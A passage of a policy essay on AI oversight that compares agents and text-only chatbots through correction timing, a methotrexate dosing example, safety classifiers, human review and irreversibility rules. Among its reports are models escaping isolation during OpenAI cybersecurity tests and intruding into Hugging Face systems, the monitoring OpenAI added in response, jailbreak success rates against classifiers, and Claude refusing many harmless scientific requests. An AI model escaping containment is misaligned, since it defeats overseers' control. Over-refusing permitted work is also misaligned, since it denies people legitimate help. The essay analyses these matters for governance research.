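Singapore, by contrast, wrote guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to consider what data and systems an agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. It then advises them to limit the agent's permissions and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

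The framework assesses individual actions, so an agent might be free to draft an invoice but need permission to pay one. It also warns that automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much, can make approval a formality. The same problem affects doctors checking AI-written drafts and officials reading a chatbot's rationale. But the framework does not cover text-only systems used for those jobs, even if a person's signature gives the text the same consequences as an agent's action.

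### The case for stricter rules on agents

Regulators still have good reasons to set extra rules for agents. With a tool call, there is no reader who might hesitate, ask a friend or never act. T, the time before the effect becomes permanent, can be less than a second when an agent deletes a file that has no backup.

Errors also accumulate when nobody reads the intermediate steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one is

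1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

A person following a chatbot's instructions for the same steps would have 50 chances to notice something wrong. She might miss most of them, but the agent's owner may not check its work until the end. The figure is not a forecast, because an agent can sometimes correct itself.

In an example from Gardhouse and colleagues, Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine for a month, and Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The losses were trivial, but they came from a long series of decisions, so checking one answer would not have revealed the problem.

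If thousands of copies of an agent share a flaw, they may all act on it before anyone objects. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can also repeat one mistake many times, but its readers differ, and some will ignore it or recognise the error.

The most serious evidence comes from 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

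OpenAI's response tied new duties to tool use. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools.

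The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. In the most urgent cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An hour is quick for an investigation but far too slow to stop an agent from deleting data or sending a password to an outside computer. For such actions, D + C is longer than T, and only blocking the action in advance can prevent the harm. OpenAI has therefore also strengthened the isolation of its research systems. It said it would revise the Preparedness Framework too. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new training practices as work in progress.

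A rule about tools is also easier to write and enforce than a rule about words. An engineer can check whether a system has a payment key or an internet connection and remove it, but nobody can check in the same way whether any sentence a chatbot writes will hurt one of its readers.

These are strong reasons to add duties when a developer connects a model to tools, but they do not justify fewer checks on a model without tools. Cutting off a chatbot's internet access would have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, but the chatbot could still give a patient the wrong dose.

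## Other ways to draw the line, tested against the evidence

A text-only system can do lasting harm, and most of what agents do with tools seems easy to reverse. The best evidence on agents is Anthropic's February 2026 study of tool calls, whose main example of an irreversible action is a piece of text.

### Nearly a million tool calls

The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Claude in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call along with the instructions and conversation around it, then judged whether the agent had any safeguards, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. By its count, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. The earlier figures of 73% with a human apparently involved and 0.8% apparently irreversible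 come from the same judgments.

These figures are less certain than the sample size makes them look. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. They could not tell real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security exercises. All the data came from one company, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the work before they release it. Human involvement was also lower on highly complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

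The researchers also saw each call in isolation, so 0.8% of calls does not mean 0.8% of jobs. If a job takes 50 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 33%.

Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work. That would make the true share of jobs smaller, but it could still be far above 0.8%.

The study's example of an irreversible call, an email to a customer, counts as an action because a tool delivered it. If a chatbot showed the customer the same message in a chat window, no tool would be involved and the sample would not include it, even though the customer could act on it in the same way.

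Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, treat delivered text even more strictly. They sort agents' actions into five classes by how well someone could undo them, and put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most irreversible class, even if the sender can delete the message. They hold that an earlier state can be fully restored only if there is a complete record of it, someone has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Their classes apply only to tool calls, but by the same reasoning a company cannot fully restore the earlier state once a member of the public has read its chatbot's answer.

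### Four criteria for oversight

The simplest criterion is whether a system has tools. Anthropic describes early chatbots as "simple question-and-answer machines" and agents as a new frontier for governance. Inspectors can check for tools, but the line is not sharp. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk about research at OpenAI, Shavit (2024) argues that the difference between agents and other systems is not binary. He points out that if a developer stops an agent from buying things but lets it send email, the agent could ask someone else to make the purchase.

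A second criterion is how independently the system works. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use separate five-level scales to rate what a system can perceive and affect and how much it does without people. A model that only drafts text from what a user supplies is at the lowest level of the first scale. They also point out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. For example, a wrong dose is no easier to reverse if the patient agreed to it.

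Independence is also hard to measure for a chatbot. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes measuring autonomy by the least help a system needs from a user to finish a task. A chatbot that answers a dosing question on the first attempt needs almost no help, so it could score as highly autonomous even though the patient decides whether to take each tablet.

Regulators could instead consider who or what receives the text. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) recommends identifying the resources that turn a recommendation into action. These could include a label printer, an official's signature or a patient's own hand.

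The remaining criterion is whether someone can find and correct an error within the time available to correct it (D + C < T). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies a similar measure to automated actions, dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the result is below one, nobody can approve each action in time. The paper treats reversibility as the most important property of an action, because reversibility "converts an error into a cost".

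Tools, independence and the recipient matter largely because they affect these times. Tools often shorten T, a system that works unobserved has a longer D, and an expert recipient usually shortens D. So each is a rough guide to whether a correction can come before the harm is permanent.

### The same dose in four places

Suppose a text-only model writes "take 10 mg of methotrexate once a day" when the right dose is 10 mg a week. In one case, a pharmacist reads the sentence before advising a patient. In another, the patient reads it alone at home. In a third, a pharmacy's software copies it onto a label without anyone approving it. In a fourth, an editor pastes it into a public website about arthritis. The table shows how much oversight each criterion would require.

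| Destination | Tools | Independence | Recipient | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Low | Low | Low: she knows the drug | Low, if she checks the prescription |
| Patient alone | Low | Low: she decides what to do | High: she cannot judge the answer | High: she may notice only when she falls ill |
| Dispensing system | High, if the label software counts as a tool | High: nobody approves the label | High: the software cannot question it | Medium, if staff audit labels daily |
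| Public website | Low | Low: an editor posts it | High: anyone may read it | High: the site cannot find its readers |

The criteria agree about the pharmacist only if she is assumed to check. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had two junior pharmacists review 213 prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital, 62 of which were inappropriate. Working alone, the pharmacists caught 34 of the 62 (55%), so a professional title is weak evidence that someone will find an error. With warnings from an AI, they caught 61 and took about half as long. Most of the errors were drugs that did not suit the diagnosis, and only 11 prescriptions had a wrong dosage, so the study does not show how often a pharmacist would miss daily methotrexate.

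For the patient alone, the criteria are evenly divided. She has full control over what happens, so the system looks safe when judged by its tools and independence, but she is poorly placed to check what it tells her. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Three language models, all now old, identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenario. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Many left out important details, and some did not pick out the right suggestion when the model made it. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

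Most of the criteria call for strict checks on the dispensing system. Models already help write the directions patients receive. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, built with data from Amazon Pharmacy, that extracts the dose and frequency from a prescription and assembles the patient's directions. But a pharmacy knows who collected each box, so if someone audits the labels every evening, staff can telephone the patient before she takes a second tablet. A rule based on tools would put the strictest checks on the pharmacy, even though it can reach its patients, and none on the chatbot that answered a woman at home.

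One of the website's many readers may be a rheumatologist who reports the mistake within an hour, so D can be short. C is the difficulty, because a corrected page reaches only the people who come back to it.

The time criterion fits these cases best but is the hardest to apply, because nobody knows T for a particular reader in advance. Regulators would have to apply it to settings, such as medical advice to the public, and estimate how long errors in each usually go unnoticed.

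### Screening and delay

For a dangerous recipe, T is close to zero, so only a check before delivery can help. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for software that screens conversations for weapons-related content. The first version cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The newer version runs a lightweight check on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check. It adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of use it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. At that rate, a billion harmless requests would produce 500,000 mistaken refusals.

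Classifiers wrongly flag specialists' questions more often than other users'. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% from a more advanced one. Larger classifiers did better, so the error rate may fall. Models can also refuse harmless scientific work even when no separate classifier is screening requests. In tests described in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of harmless ones.

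Wrong doses are harder to screen for than text about weapons, because "once a day" is correct for most tablets, so the checker needs to know the drug and what the doctor prescribed. Liu and colleagues gave their model the official leaflet for each drug, which cut the share of prescriptions it made false claims about from 19.7% to 4.7%. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, suggest going further by using preapproved answers for specific high-stakes questions. They drew their list of risks from 52 reported incidents but did not measure how much each safeguard helps.

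A developer can also hold an answer back for a while. If W is the length of the delay and D starts when the model writes the text, the condition for a successful correction becomes

D + C < T + W.

The delay helps only if somebody or something checks the text during W. Otherwise the reader gets the same error later.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep W near zero. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model asynchronously so that users do not have to wait for the check to finish. This may be good enough for a wrong dose, since a warning ten seconds later in the same conversation would probably reach the patient before she had opened the box, but the same warning would come too late for a recipe that the user had already copied.

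### Referral to a person

Human review can remove many errors, but it takes time. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions were particularly hard to spot because the reviewer had to remember something that was not on the page.

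Review can also use up the time that AI was supposed to save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-written replies to patients and finds that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts and did not consistently save time. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations.

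Having people review every answer from a popular chatbot would be too expensive. The unaided pharmacists in Shanghai took 2.33 minutes per prescription. If a chatbot gave a hypothetical ten million medical answers a day, checking them at that speed would take about 48,500 pharmacists working eight hours each. If software referred only one answer in a thousand, 49 pharmacists would be enough, but the result would depend mostly on whether the software picked the answers that needed review.

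Adding approvals also has limits. Shavit warns that people with too many actions to approve will start to rubber-stamp them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal scholar's warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic therefore advises governments not to require human approval of every action. Watching for trouble works for software because bad code often fails a test, but a patient may not notice a wrong dose because it looks much like a right one.

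### Limits on long conversations

The case for capping long conversations is mostly indirect. OpenAI has acknowledged that some safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer, but Fang and colleagues found only a correlation between heavy use and loneliness.

A limit on conversation length could also cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. When a conversation gets long, a company could instead run a slower check on the whole exchange or offer the user a person to talk to. A trial could randomly assign heavy users to the ordinary service or to one with such a check, and count how often the chatbot kept agreeing with false or dangerous beliefs.

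### Notices and corrections

After a text is delivered, a company can warn readers, correct the error or pay for the damage. Which of these is enough depends on what the reader has lost. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, and the airline had to refund money after he brought a case. Stanley and Lettie list the incident as false information about a policy that a user then acted on. The refund put the passenger more or less back where he had been, so a remedy after the event worked.

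General notices take less effort but also do less. Stanley and Lettie describe how New York City's public chatbot gave answers that conflicted with the city's policies, including some that could have led users to break the law. The city added a disclaimer and described the launch as a period of testing. A disclaimer might make later users more careful, but earlier users could not learn from it which answers had been wrong.

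In experiments with corrective chatbots, corrections worked much better when they addressed an individual reader's actual mistake. Companies could deliver such corrections in the conversation where the error occurred, ideally after an automatic check within seconds of the answer, before the reader has acted or left.

### A threshold for preventive rules

Some researchers want the law to shift from repair to prevention when a harm is permanent. In *Beyond Remediation*, Duseja calls a harm effectively irreversible if nobody can restore the affected person or system to functional equivalence within a period that matters for governance. The proposal has four tracks and would complement existing rules. Repairable harms would stay under ordinary remedies, and local irreversible harms would fall under strict liability. Systemic irreversible harms, such as mass misinformation, would require precautions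 in product design. Economic policy would address job losses that occur because automation works as intended.

A harm counts as systemic only if it also damages trust or standing across many decisions and spreads faster than anyone can correct it. For these harms, Duseja would require traceable human oversight, auditable limits on how uncertain a system may be when it makes particular decisions, steps that slow users down, and records of where content came from.

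The distinction between local and systemic harm works poorly in the patient's case. Her death from a wrong dose would be irreversible but local, so the main response would be strict liability, which compensates her family only after she has died. The prospect of paying might make a company more careful beforehand, but only if families can find out what the chatbot wrote and prove that it caused the death. The lawsuits against OpenAI show that both can be difficult.

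Many local harms can also add up to a large one without spreading. In an invented example, a chatbot gives two million answers a year about a dangerous drug. One in 10,000 is wrong, and 30% of the wrong answers permanently harm a patient before anyone corrects them. That makes 60 patients a year, and each would look like an isolated case. A check that stopped 90% of the wrong answers before delivery would reduce the number to six. A notice that reached half of the 60 patients in time would reduce it to 30.

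A threshold that fits the evidence better would treat spread as one of the things that make a loss larger. Let p be the chance that a text is harmful, q the chance that the harm becomes permanent before a correction takes effect, and L the size of the loss. A regulator would require checks before delivery where

p × q × L

is greater than the cost of the checks, including the cost of wrongly blocked answers. Tools would still matter under this test, because they often raise q.

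Some philosophers would give irreversible harm even more weight. *Metis AI* (2026) cites Hans Jonas, who argued for giving disproportionate weight to irreversible catastrophes. That is reasonable for a request for a pathogen recipe, but applied to everyday medical questions, it could lead to refusals that cause irreversible harm themselves, as in the earlier example of the poisoned child.

### All speech is irreversible in some sense

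Sunstein's point that every loss is irreversible in some sense applies to reading too, so a test based only on whether a text has permanent effects would cover every text. In Waghmare and Sufi's classification, for example, a thank-you note to a customer falls in the same class as a leaked medical record, because both deliver content to an outsider. They say that reversibility should not replace an assessment of severity. In the formula above, L is practically zero for the thank-you note, so the note would need no check.

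### Books and search engines carry similar risks

People misunderstood health information long before chatbots. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the comparison group could use any source they liked, and most used a search engine or their own knowledge. Most participants in every group chose the wrong course of action, and the chatbot groups did no worse than the comparison group. This supports the objection that the problem predates chatbots. But people using chatbots were significantly worse at identifying a relevant condition. The comparison group's odds of identifying one were 1.76 times as high. Current models might narrow that gap, although much of the problem lay in what people told the models and what they did with the answers.

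Printed and online sources also have a shorter D in one respect. Everyone who opens a drug handbook sees the same dose, so any pharmacist who owns a copy can find a mistake and report it, whereas a chatbot's mistake may appear in only one private conversation.

The time criterion applies equally to human and AI text, so the public website gets the same rating whoever wrote the sentence. Societies already check some human texts before anyone acts on them. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* notes that China requires every prescription to be reviewed before dispensing, and cites research in which rigorous review cut medication errors by more than half. This review is required even though the doctors who write the prescriptions have far more training than the patient at home.

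### Screening restricts speech and privacy

A government that orders companies to block answers in advance restricts what people may read. American courts are especially wary of such orders, and they have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The concern is also practical, as the high refusal rates on advanced chemistry and harmless biological sequences show. A researcher may lose access to lawful information because a classifier cannot distinguish her work from a threat.

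The objection is strongest against a broad duty to screen for anything harmful, and weaker against a duty limited to a few kinds of severe and rapid harm, particularly if users can appeal to a person. Brandeis himself recommended more speech as the remedy only where there was time for it to work. Governments can also choose measures that leave the original message unchanged, such as requiring a second message with the official dosing instructions.

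Privacy depends on whether software or a person does the checking. An automatic screen can scan everyone's conversations without showing them to anyone. Liu and colleagues ran their model entirely on a hospital's own network, so no prescription left the hospital. Referral to a person is more intrusive, and if users hide suicidal thoughts to avoid it, the harm is hard to measure because the only trace in the records will be fewer alarming messages.

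### A vague test is hard to enforce

A company needs to know which rules apply before it releases a product, but people disagree about which actions can be undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, one of the two researchers rated 148 tools with an AI's help. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools and were higher for 67 of the other 73. The disagreements often came from different assumptions about whether an outsider would see the result and who had the power to restore the earlier state. A regulator and a company would have the same disagreements with more money at stake, although the researcher's ratings were not an independent test of the labels.

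*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes giving military agents an irreversibility budget. Each action gets a score from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible, and the agent must stop for human authorisation when the running total reaches a limit. The rule is clear once the scores exist, but someone still has to judge whether an email to a customer scores 0.2 or 0.9.

A rule would be easier to enforce if it tested how well people in a particular setting find errors. An inspector could plant wrong answers in a pharmacy's or hospital's system, as researchers did with draft replies to patients, then count how many the staff caught and how quickly. If they caught all of 59 planted errors, the inspector could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Staff who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so the errors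 should arrive unannounced over several months.

Bean and colleagues recommend that companies test medical chatbots on real users before release. Inspectors cannot plant dangerous advice in a real patient's conversation, but these trials could include planted errors in imaginary scenarios. If most volunteers accepted a wrong dose of methotrexate and few looked at the box, a regulator would have evidence for requiring a check before the chatbot's advice is delivered, whether or not the chatbot had any tools.
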